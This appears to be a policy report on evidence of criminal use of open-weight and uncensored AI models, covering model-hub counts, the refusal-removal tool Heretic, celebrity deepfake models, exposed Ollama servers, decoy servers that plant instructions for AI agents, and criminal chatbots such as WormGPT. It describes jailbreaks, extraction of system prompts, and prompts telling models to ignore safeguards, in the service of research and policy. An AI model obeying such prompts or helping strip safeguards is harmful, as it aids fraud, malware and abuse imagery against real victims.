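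| CBS News | More than 8,000 models | October 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" |

Each method counts something different, so these figures don't form a trend. Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and some labelled datasets. They then trained software to extend the labels to related models, on the principle that a model built from uncensored models or harmful data is probably uncensored too. This method can find uncensored models whose descriptions contain no telltale words.

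They checked a random sample of 84 of their 11,598 models and judged all 84 uncensored. If the sample was fair, at least 96.5 per cent of the full list should be uncensored by their definition, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But that definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on the list, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French developer Mistral. The top ten models, most of them ordinary releases of this kind, account for nearly half of the list's downloads. The download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people want a model with its safeguards removed.

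Sokhansanj's keywords included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay", which could match a harmless storytelling model. 10a Labs used a similar search and had GPT-5 read the results. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of 17,727 candidates (30 per cent) as false matches, which suggests that keyword searches alone can badly inflate the count. But no human checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate of the final count is unknown.

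Copying is the biggest source of confusion in counts of uncensored models. Of the 12,360 repositories 10a Labs counted, only 3,471 held original uncensored models. Another 8,164 held copies compressed to fit on a home computer, and the rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Treating all 12,360 as separate models would overstate the number of originals by a factor of three or four.

### Growth since late 2025

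The number of original models has nevertheless grown quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new ones a month in the 22 months before the release of Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of refusals, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of new models made with Heretic rose from none in October 2025 to 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how a model works internally, but Heretic needs only a single typed command.

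The number of accounts publishing original uncensored models also rose, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. This is probably a better sign of wider participation than the number of models, since one person with an automated tool can publish many. For example, one account used Heretic on 72 families of models in 79 days, which raised the number of models substantially but isn't evidence of demand for them.

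The copies are more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of them. The largest, mradermacher, accepts public requests for models to compress, and 10a Labs counted about 3,000 discussions there. These requests are among the few public signs of demand, and a government analyst could read them without asking Hugging Face for data.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main platform for sharing program code, for software that uses these models. It found 1,643 applications and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, or designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

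That increase began before Heretic existed. 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43 per cent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in 14 per cent. A government that watched only Hugging Face could therefore miss much of how people get models.

The GitHub descriptions usually give more information about intended use than a model's page does. But published code isn't evidence of a crime, since a tool called a malware generator may not work or may have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 "stars", or users' bookmarks, in total, an average of seven each.

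### Image models of real people

The evidence about image models is more specific, because many are named after the person they depict. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected details of every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

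Most of these were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing image model. With a powerful home graphics card, someone can make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. "Celebrity" is a loose label, since one model depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues then manually examined a second set, of 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were built to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Models of real people made up 18 per cent of those examined on Civitai and 4 per cent on Hugging Face. The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers used different download thresholds for the two sites and looked only at LoRAs on Civitai.

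The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2 per cent "nude". The second figure probably seriously understates sexual use. Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to keep their descriptions tame, and a model with no sexual tags may still produce such images.

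The police can use the models' names as a list of possible victims, which they rarely get from language models. They could contact the people depicted before any image had surfaced, or search for images of them elsewhere. The list would leave out anyone, such as a classmate or a former partner, targeted with a model that its maker kept private.

Supply was again concentrated. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. About half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

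### Rules and removals

Hawkins and colleagues reviewed the two sites' rules as of about December 2024. Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive depictions of real people but not the models that could make them, so a model could comply as long as its sample pictures weren't sexual or suggestive. Hugging Face had the stricter rule, but Hawkins and colleagues still found 197 such models there.

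Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face generally enforces its rules only after a user reports something. They found that 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models on their list had a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available. Casper and colleagues say that platforms hosting huge numbers of models can struggle to find the ones that break their rules, because nobody can test every model.

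Platforms publish some figures on enforcement. Civitai, which follows child safety principles from the organisation Thorn, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse material, and removing five to ten models a month. These figures suggest that screening blocks some harmful uploads, but to judge how well it works, a government would also need to know how long the removed models had been available, how often they had been downloaded, and how many different accounts made the 400 attempts.

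Removing a model from one account often has little effect on its availability. 10a Labs calculated that people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually under other accounts. The 192 originals from one popular producer, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Originals from other producers averaged about two, and some probably had none. Removing the original is therefore unlikely to make a popular model unavailable, though it may be enough for an obscure one.

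Triangle104, one of the three largest copying accounts, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all 936 of its compressed models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner closed it. According to 10a Labs, other copies of the models still circulate.

Removing a model also removes its description, download total and link to the parent model, so a researcher who starts a month later won't know the model was ever there. A government could preserve this evidence by taking regular snapshots of public pages, which requires no special access. It could also record each file's hash for later forensic work.

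Copies also spread to other platforms. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other sites. None of the three counts of language models systematically covered ModelScope, a Chinese platform. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face took abliterated models down. Stricter enforcement on Hugging Face could therefore reduce casual use but make the remaining use harder to count.

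Who owns Hugging Face may also affect access to the records. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Nvidia sells the chips on which many people run open-weight models, and it signed the July letter that urged policymakers not to prohibit them. As Hugging Face's owner, it would have a commercial interest in how the public saw any misuse figures the platform released.

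### The SentinelOne and Censys scan

Outsiders can sometimes find a self-hosted model if the computer running it accepts connections from the internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published the results of a 293-day search for such computers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to everyone, and many people make that change without adding a password.

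A scanner tries to connect to a huge number of internet addresses and checks whether the reply looks like Ollama's. An open server lists its models and what they can do. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, counted 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries from 7.23 million observations. About 30 per cent were in China and 20 per cent in the United States, according to Reuters.

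The total of 175,108 servers is much larger than the number open at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for 76 per cent of the observations. An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (September 2025), identified 10,600 servers with high confidence. These two smaller figures give governments a better estimate of how many open servers a criminal could use today.

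Most of the servers ran small or medium-sized models. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. About 72 per cent of the compressed versions used four bits per weight, which suits ordinary hardware. The scan can therefore help in choosing which small models to test, but it provides little information on the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home.

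Almost half the servers advertised "tool calling", the ability to use other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, since a stranger might be able to make such a server run code or retrieve private files. But a server may advertise the feature simply because the model supports it, so the figure doesn't show how many owners had connected any tools.

The best evidence of the models' purpose came from system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user types a message. According to Reuters, the researchers could read these prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5 per cent of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity, including hacking, harassment, theft of personal data, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

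Multiplying those two percentages gives about 1.9 per cent of all the models observed as the share with a visible and potentially harmful prompt. The true share with a harmful purpose could be higher, because the three quarters of models without a visible prompt may also have had harmful instructions. It could also be lower, because "could enable" is a broad test that a prompt for a legitimate security tool might meet. SentinelLABS also found 201 servers with standard "uncensored" prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards, and it called this number a lower bound.

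None of these figures measures what people asked the models. A system prompt indicates a model's intended use, but people can still use a model with a harmless system prompt for crime.

### Who leaves a server open

The scan covers only people who changed Ollama's default setting and left the server unprotected. It misses anyone who kept the default, including criminals. Criminals who need to reach the model from elsewhere can use an encrypted connection or a password, as a competent administrator would. The sample therefore consists mostly of careless or inexperienced operators.

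Scans could greatly understate the share of Ollama users who are criminals if criminals secure their servers more carefully than other users do. Suppose 50,000 people run Ollama and 1,000 of them, or 2 per cent, are criminals. If 5 per cent of the others leave their servers open but only 0.5 per cent of the criminals do, a scan will find 2,450 ordinary servers and five criminal ones. Criminals would make up 0.2 per cent of the sample, a tenth of their true share. Nobody knows the real rates, and unskilled criminals may be as careless as anyone else.

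A second difficulty is that the owner of an open server may be the victim. Anyone who finds the server can use it for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were clearly using this spare capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". If a fraudster writes emails on a hobbyist's computer in another country, the scan records the hobbyist's address and system prompt.

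The owners of exposed servers are also hard to trace. By one method of classification, 56 per cent of the servers were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, and many of these servers were probably in people's homes. Only those companies could identify which customer had a given address. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method.

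Researchers can learn a little more by questioning the models. Censys sent two questions to each of the 10,600 servers in its scan, asking what the model's purpose was and what its prompt said. About 1,500 replied to at least one. Before doing the same, a government would need to check whether its law allows officials to use someone else's computer in this way.

### Honeypots for AI agents

Honeypots, or decoy servers, can record behaviour that a scan can't. It is hard, though, to tell an AI agent from the scripts that constantly probe every public server. An agent reads each reply before choosing its next command, whereas a script sends its commands in a fixed order, largely regardless of the replies.

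A decoy can exploit this difference by hiding an instruction in its replies, such as a request to run a particular harmless command. An ordinary script will ignore the instruction, but an agent may follow it. A person might follow it too, so the decoy can also measure how quickly the intruder responds. An intruder who sensibly answers an unexpected page of text within a second or two is unlikely to be human. These tests will miss agents that resist planted instructions or run on slow hardware.

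Since agents are probably still a small minority of intruders, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a decoy receives a million visits, ten of them from agents. A test that detects six of the ten and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others would produce about 16 alarms, ten of them false. Flagging only visitors that both obey the instruction and reply quickly would remove many false alarms but miss more agents.

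The known detections are individual cases, too few to estimate a rate. In one, Zenity Labs caught an agent on its way to a French auction site but could not identify the model.

Decoy servers are generally poor at identifying which model an agent runs on. A decoy that imitates an ordinary company server records only the agent's commands, and many models could have issued the same ones. The decoy could include a prompt for the model's name, but models often misidentify themselves, and the operator can instruct the agent to give a false name. The agent's speed and phrasing might narrow the possibilities.

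A decoy that imitates an open Ollama server is more promising for studying open-weight models. Attackers who want free computing power will send it their complete prompts, as one hacking tool did to the server that Sysdig was monitoring. But this method reaches only people who use strangers' servers without permission, and a criminal with a suitable graphics card can run a model on their own computer instead.

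## Cybercrime forums and the trade in uncensored models

Criminals who don't want to run a model themselves can pay to use one that someone else runs. Sellers advertise "uncensored" models on criminal forums and on the messaging service Telegram, where researchers and police can read the adverts, buy the products and try to find out which model each product uses.

Whether a seller's product runs on a closed or an open-weight model affects who could detect misuse. If the seller is reselling a closed model under a new name, the model's developer still receives every buyer's prompts, but if the seller self-hosts an open-weight model, only the seller receives them.

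### Watching the forums

Universities and security companies collect most of the published evidence by scraping, or copying posts in bulk with software. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database, CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model". They kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and later added data up to 10 July 2026.

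Nobody can read that many discussions, so the results depend on how researchers choose which ones to read. Hughes and colleagues drew some at random, used software to group others by topic, and used gpt-oss-20b, running on their own machines, to pick out discussions of AI-assisted coding. About four in five of the model's choices were relevant, but relying on them alone would have been "wholly misleading", because they missed more common uses of AI that the researchers hadn't told the model to look for. The topic software failed to assign a topic to 44 per cent of the discussions on six boards devoted to AI, so its monthly counts are probably too low.

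Scraping reaches only what an ordinary member can see. An investigator has to pose as a criminal and gain the members' trust to enter an invitation-only group. A leaked copy of a forum's database can also reveal data such as private messages, email addresses and login records, though whoever leaked it may have removed or altered some of the data.

Governments can read the published studies, buy data from security companies or run their own undercover accounts. Cambridge licenses CrimeBB to academic researchers, so a ministry might need a university partner to use it. The published work is more useful for policy than for catching offenders, because Hughes and colleagues didn't name the forums or try to identify their members, and they reworded the posts they quoted.

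### WormGPT and the Malla study

WormGPT was the first of these products to become well known. Its creator announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from EleutherAI. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs named the man he believed was behind it, and WormGPT closed the same day.

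Hughes and colleagues found a post by people who claimed to have developed a widely reported criminal chatbot, which the paper doesn't name. The posters said it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the main academic study of this trade, searched 13,353 listings on nine criminal markets and forums and found 14 services, which it called "Mallas", short for malicious applications of large language models. The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and offered to pay if there wasn't one. They obtained nine products, two of them free. The seller of a product called DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked how well it worked, and refused to deal with them. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the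 same thing.

The researchers identified the models by reading the source code of some products and the network traffic of others. For three services, they also trained software to recognise which of six candidate models had written a set of answers. The software was right about 87 per cent of the time in tests, but it could not identify any model outside those six.

Six of the nine products used closed models from OpenAI, two were jailbreak prompts, and only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model, a modified copy of Llama 2 that anyone could download. FreedomGPT's buyers paid $10 for 100 messages. Lin and colleagues also describe two of the closed OpenAI models as "uncensored" because those models did little to refuse harmful requests, so even in research the word doesn't reliably indicate open weights.

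OpenAI retired those two models on 4 January 2024, and the three services that depended on them, DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, stopped working. Meta could not have disabled FreedomGPT in this way.

The study's headline figure of 212 Mallas consists of 14 services and 198 free chatbots that people had built on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites. Only two of the 198 used an open-weight model, but this is weak evidence of criminals' preferences, because the websites supply the models and someone who self-hosts a model doesn't need the websites. Lin and colleagues counted a chatbot if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request in one of three attempts. This test shows what the chatbot could do, and the chatbot's description suggested a bad purpose, but neither shows that a criminal used it.

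Prices for the 14 services ranged from about $5 to $199 a month, with no clear link between price and quality. The products weren't very good. The 22 runnable programs they produced to exploit two known software flaws all failed. Volunteers recognised 78 per cent of the products' fraudulent emails, compared with 69 per cent of fraudulent emails that predated such models. These results describe the models of 2023 and are a poor guide to what a seller could offer now.

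Lin and colleagues also looked for the products' output in real attacks and found no match. They had only 71 fraudulent emails to compare with the output, and a model rarely produces the same text twice, so the lack of a match is weak evidence that nobody used the products.

### Products sold since 2024

Other sellers have since reused the WormGPT name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two versions advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, and used jailbreaks to extract their standing instructions. The version that "keanu" sold from February 2025 was xAI's closed model Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The version that "xzin0vich" sold from October 2024 had instructions that mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and its output included technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

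Simonovich was highly confident in the Mixtral finding. A chatbot can be wrong about its own identity, but a seller has little reason to plant a misleading reference to Mixtral in instructions that buyers aren't meant to see. He didn't establish where the model was running. The seller could have hosted it or paid an inference provider, which would have had records.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites a press report about another product, Xanthorox, supposedly built for hacking and designed to run on private servers. If the report is true, Xanthorox would be the clearest case of a self-hosted criminal model. But the paper doesn't report any test of it, and sellers have an obvious reason to say their product runs on private servers, since this assures buyers that no AI company can read their prompts.

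| Product | Advertised | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | Reportedly open-weight GPT-J; test buyers paid and got nothing |
| FraudGPT, BLACKHATGPT | 2023 | Model unknown; test buyers paid and got nothing |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | 2023 | Jailbreak prompts |
| BadGPT, EscapeGPT, XXXGPT | 2023 | Closed GPT-3.5 |
| DarkGPT, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT | 2023 | Closed OpenAI Davinci models |
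| FreedomGPT | 2023 | Modified open-weight Llama 2 |
| WormGPT ("xzin0vich") | 2024 | Probably open-weight Mixtral, host unknown |
| WormGPT ("keanu") | 2025 | Closed Grok |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | Said to run on private servers; no test reported by De Gregorio |

Of the 11 products that Lin and colleagues or Simonovich managed to obtain, seven used closed models and two used open-weight ones. These results don't support a claim by the news site CyberScoop that sellers usually assemble such products from open-source models. None of the tests proved that a seller was hosting an open-weight model on their own hardware.

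By 2026 much of the trade was in access to ordinary closed models. Hughes and colleagues found an active market in accounts for the main chatbots, and a notable rise since January in fraudulent offers of cheap access to Claude. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described more professional ways of getting access, in which attackers used software to open accounts in bulk, pool them and relay requests through them. This hides each user's activity and makes bans less effective. The named groups it linked to these tools were connected to China, so they may not be typical of ordinary criminals.

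### Whether criminals choose open or closed models

Forum members' complaints are the best evidence of which models they prefer and why. According to Hughes and colleagues, members found it increasingly hard to jailbreak the main closed models after late 2024, and a jailbreak that worked might last only a few days. They began sharing jailbreaks for open models that run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because the developer cannot update a copy running offline. But the open models needed expensive hardware, and members found them slower and much less useful.

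Many criminals also do not need an uncensored model. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly used AI for routine programming, websites and marketing text, which closed models will usually produce on request. From January 2026, members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. Some worked hard to keep using it for requests it would normally refuse. One described a jailbreak that began an answer in Gemini and finished it in Claude.

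The forums contain a few signs that people are using open models. Members reported that DeepSeek refused fewer requests than the American models, and in early 2025 one posted instructions for using DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware. Another member replied that defenders should celebrate if this was how criminals now worked. In a discussion of sexual scams, someone said he had seen people give a "local AI" a profile and a set of pictures and let it talk to victims by itself, though he thought it was easy to spot. This account is second-hand, but it describes a kind of use that no developer could see.

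Keyword counts are of limited help for this question. Hughes and colleagues charted how often members mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, but not Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. ChatGPT was mentioned most, and WormGPT never appeared in as many as 25 discussions at a time. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, searched for Llama and Ollama but counted them in the same category as ChatGPT and Claude, so the total doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

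The Dread study found its AI-related terms in only 0.40 per cent of posts and 0.27 per cent of comments. WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names came up 109 times, compared with 375 for ChatGPT. A warning that FraudGPT is a scam would count the same as a recommendation.

The preference for closed models seems real for the period and the people that Hughes and colleagues studied, but it may not last. Their data end six days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and the complaints about weak offline models came mostly from 2024 and 2025. The strongest open models have improved since then, although they still need hardware that few forum members are likely to own.

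### From talk to use

Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to criminal chatbots and much speculation about the future of hacking, but no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully. They think forum members often tried these products for fun or to feel part of a hacker community. They report that discussion of the products has declined since early 2024.

They also compared their findings with a study by Benoît Dupont and colleagues, who analysed 160 discussions collected by security companies. Dupont's team found that forum members mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream models and had little success with models made specifically for crime. The agreement makes the findings more credible because the two teams used different data, though both sets came from forums.

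Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that skilled criminals may keep quiet about tools that work, and that their data exclude invitation-only groups. They reply that a useful method would normally lead someone to sell guides, add-ons or a service based on it, and they found almost no such market. This is a good argument about anything criminals can charge for, but it is weaker for self-hosting, because legitimate platforms already distribute free modified models and the software to run them. Someone who downloads an abliterated model from Hugging Face has nothing to buy from a criminal forum and may have no reason to mention it there. Forum evidence therefore probably undercounts the use of open models more than the use of closed ones, which require accounts, jailbreaks and ways round bans that other people can sell.

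Adverts can cause the opposite error. Simonovich showed that two products would write a fraudulent email and a program to steal passwords, but he named no victim. The OECD's incident monitor, in its entry *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), classified a news article about his findings as an incident in which AI had directly led to harm. If a government added such entries to a count of AI-enabled crimes, the count would wrongly include tests like his.

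Security companies also gain from alarm. Simonovich's article recommends several of Cato's own products as protection. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of its claim that the two products it describes are "a new AI security risk" for businesses, but not of the leaked instructions, which other researchers could try to reproduce. Academics have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of the AI industry and advise policymakers not to panic. Their findings are more persuasive when they reflect well on the industry, such as the finding that AI companies' safeguards make misuse noticeably harder for beginners.

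### Payments, customer lists and seized servers

Payments are better evidence than forum discussion, but they still need careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, which received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That would pay for roughly 240 monthly subscriptions at the price they recorded, about €109, or about five private installations at €5,000. The Bitcoin address received 27 payments averaging $992, while the other received 57 averaging $27, less than the cheapest advertised subscription. The number of customers is therefore unknown.

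The payments also continued for five weeks after WormGPT reportedly closed. Some buyers may have paid and received nothing, as happened to Lin and colleagues, whose payment could be part of the total.

A seller's customer list would show how many people had paid, and renewals would be better evidence that they found the product useful. Telegram channel membership is a poor substitute for these records. The channel for xzin0vich's WormGPT had about 7,500 members, but anyone curious could join, including journalists and security researchers.

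Prices could also be informative if someone recorded them regularly. In 2023 one forum seller offered fake nude images of any woman for $1 each, or 50 for $40. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well mainstream safeguards work, since people are less likely to pay for something that a popular chatbot will make for free. However, prices would also fall if more sellers began using open image models, so a government would need to know which models sellers use.

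If police seized a seller's server, they might find the model's files or a key for a closed model's API, along with the instructions that shaped the product's behaviour. Any saved prompts would show what buyers had asked for, and investigators could compare them with fraudulent emails or malware that victims had reported. A match would link a particular model to a particular crime, which adverts and forum posts cannot do. The server would not reveal anything about criminals who downloaded a model themselves and never bought from a seller.

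## Intelligence agencies, police and abuse-image hotlines

Academics and security companies can read a criminal forum or buy a criminal chatbot, but only a state can lawfully tap someone's internet connection, seize their computer or force a company to hand over its records. Some of these powers give access to models on private machines, but most require investigators to have a suspect first.

### What each power could reveal

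A gang that uses an open-weight model to write messages for an investment scam might run it on an office computer or a rented server.

| Method | What it could show | When investigators could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Informant or undercover officer | That the gang has a model, and what it is for | Possibly before there are any victims |
| Interception | Gang members' conversations about the model, and encrypted traffic to a rented server | Once they have a suspect or a server's address |
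| Records from a cloud company or platform | Who rented the server, or whose account downloaded the model | Once they have an account, payment or network address to ask about |
| Hacking the gang's computers | Prompts and answers while the scam is running | Once they have identified the computers |
| Seizing the computers | The model's files, and any prompts and answers the software saved | After a search or arrest |

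An informant in a scam gang could alert the police earliest, but might know only that the gang uses "AI". If a scammer runs the model on their own computer, the prompts never cross a network and can't be intercepted. If the gang runs it on a rented server, an agency that taps the connection can usually see only when data was sent and how much. The agency may learn more from the gang's phone calls, for example if someone asks a colleague to restart the model.

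Renting a server for a large model is expensive enough to leave a conspicuous bill. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, gives prices for running a frontier open-weight model released that July. The hardware would cost roughly £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. But a gang that only needs scam messages can avoid the expense by using a much smaller model.

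The gang could also pay an inference provider. Balston reviewed the documentation of five prominent providers of open-weight models and found that none publicly described a mandatory safety filter on every prompt and answer, though some may do more than they document. A provider with no such filter might store the gang's prompts without anyone looking at them, so the police would have to suspect the gang without a tip from the provider.

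When a suspect uses a closed model, investigators can seek user data from its developer. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material, and they used the warrant to seek the identity of a ChatGPT user. They have since arrested a suspect. If the user had been running an open-weight model on their own computer, investigators would have had no company to serve with the warrant.

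### How British law applies

RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. Balston accepts that most documented misuse so far has involved closed models. He argues that the UK should act now because police, policymakers and researchers need time to develop relationships, guidance and technical skills.

The main statute is the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which predates ChatGPT by six years. Under the Act, police with the right authorisation can ask anyone for communications data, which covers who communicated, when and where, but not what they said. However, they can compel only a "telecommunications operator" to provide it. The Act defines this as anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled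 from there.

That definition seems to cover a cloud company that rents servers to British customers. It probably also covers an inference provider, because customers send it messages over a network, and the Act's definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing. It fits a developer that only publishes the model file much less well, but such a developer has no record of the file's use to hand over anyway. Police can also use other powers, such as search warrants and court orders for business records, to seek evidence from companies outside the definition.

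Whether a jury hears about a prompt can also depend on how the police obtained it. British courts generally can't admit intercepted communications as evidence, but they can admit material that police obtained by hacking a device, which the Act calls equipment interference. If the gang sends its prompts to a rented server, a copy intercepted on the way might therefore be useful only as intelligence, while a copy taken from the server's disk could help convict someone. Lawyers argued at length over the same distinction in British prosecutions based on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French police hacked.

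Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* calls the powers on equipment interference (hacking) ambiguous and argues that courts should admit intercept evidence. It also notes that police have established procedures for copying a seized computer, but none for hacking one safely and reliably. If a suspect runs a self-hosted model, hacking may be the only way to read the prompts before an arrest. A defence lawyer could then ask whether the police software had altered the files it was meant to copy.

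The communications regulator, Ofcom, has a separate power to demand information from online services. On 30 October 2026 a court rejected a challenge to this power by Meta, X and TikTok. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), Ofcom decides what information it requires, and a court will intervene only if the decision is irrational or the demand disproportionate. Ofcom can send a notice to anyone it believes has the information or could generate it. A site where users share model files might therefore have to disclose how many abusive models it had removed and how often people had downloaded them. The case concerned social media, so this use of the power remains untested.

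The British government may also gain powers over AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The article is critical commentary, and the ministers may see the powers as narrower than Smith does. Such tests would add evidence about what models can do, but not about how people use them.

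### Objections to wider collection

Broader collection would mostly reach people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 200,000 people download an uncensored model and 200 of them intend to commit a crime with it. A government that monitored everyone who downloaded it would be watching 999 innocent people for each would-be criminal. Some of those innocent people would be security staff or lawyers who run the model on their own systems to protect clients' secrets.

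Cloud companies present a similar problem. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that governments could require these companies to look beyond billing and usage records to find out what customers are doing with the computing power they rent. Many of the companies use encryption to prevent themselves from looking, and promise customers confidentiality. A law that made them inspect customers' work would improve the evidence on self-hosted models but weaken security for everyone else on the same servers.

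American lawyers are also debating how easily investigators should be able to read hosted prompts. A lecture published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that US law already requires a warrant for the prompts and answers that AI companies store. These logs can amount to a comprehensive record of someone's life. If this is right, American investigators need evidence of a crime before reading the logs, so hosted prompts often can't provide the first lead either.

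The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2025) objected to British rules that let a minister review companies' planned changes to their services. It argued that ministers with this power in 2022 could have stopped Meta from adding end-to-end encryption to Facebook Messenger. A similar veto could help an agency keep its access to a service that hosts models, but a user could respond by moving the model to their own computer.

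The agencies' own use of AI adds to the concern, because it lets them search far more of what they collect. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* compares the change AI could bring to surveillance with the spread of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s. It criticises the almost total secrecy of this work and British agencies' exemption from many of the rules on AI. Privacy International also concludes that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps.

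The government takes a different view of the Act. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) credited the Act's powers with keeping millions of people safe and praised the independent commissioners who oversee them. An audit by those commissioners could show whether agencies are using their powers lawfully, but not necessarily whether extra collection had improved knowledge of open-weight models. A government should have to demonstrate that improvement before asking to collect more.

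### Public assessments

Agencies publish some of their conclusions, usually without the evidence. In a judgement about AI in general, not just open-weight models, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says AI will "almost certainly" continue to make computer intrusions more effective and efficient. On the British government's standard scale, that means a probability of at least 95 per cent.

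According to RUSI's summary, the NCSC judges that the spread of open-source and commercially available models will enable a wider range of people to carry out attacks. The judgement covers both kinds of model together, so it provides no estimate of how much the open ones contribute.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop reported that they also listed weaknesses that AI would be good at exploiting, including old systems, slow software updates and poor login controls. An organisation should fix these weaknesses whether its attacker uses a closed model such as Claude or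 an open-weight one such as Qwen, so the agencies had little reason to distinguish between the two. Their warning is useful to defenders but shouldn't count as evidence that criminals are using open-weight models.

Commentators connected the warning to open models more directly than the agencies did. Uren read it as an admission that nobody can now restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. CyberScoop added an estimate, also not from the agencies, that open models had trailed the leading companies by six to eight months.

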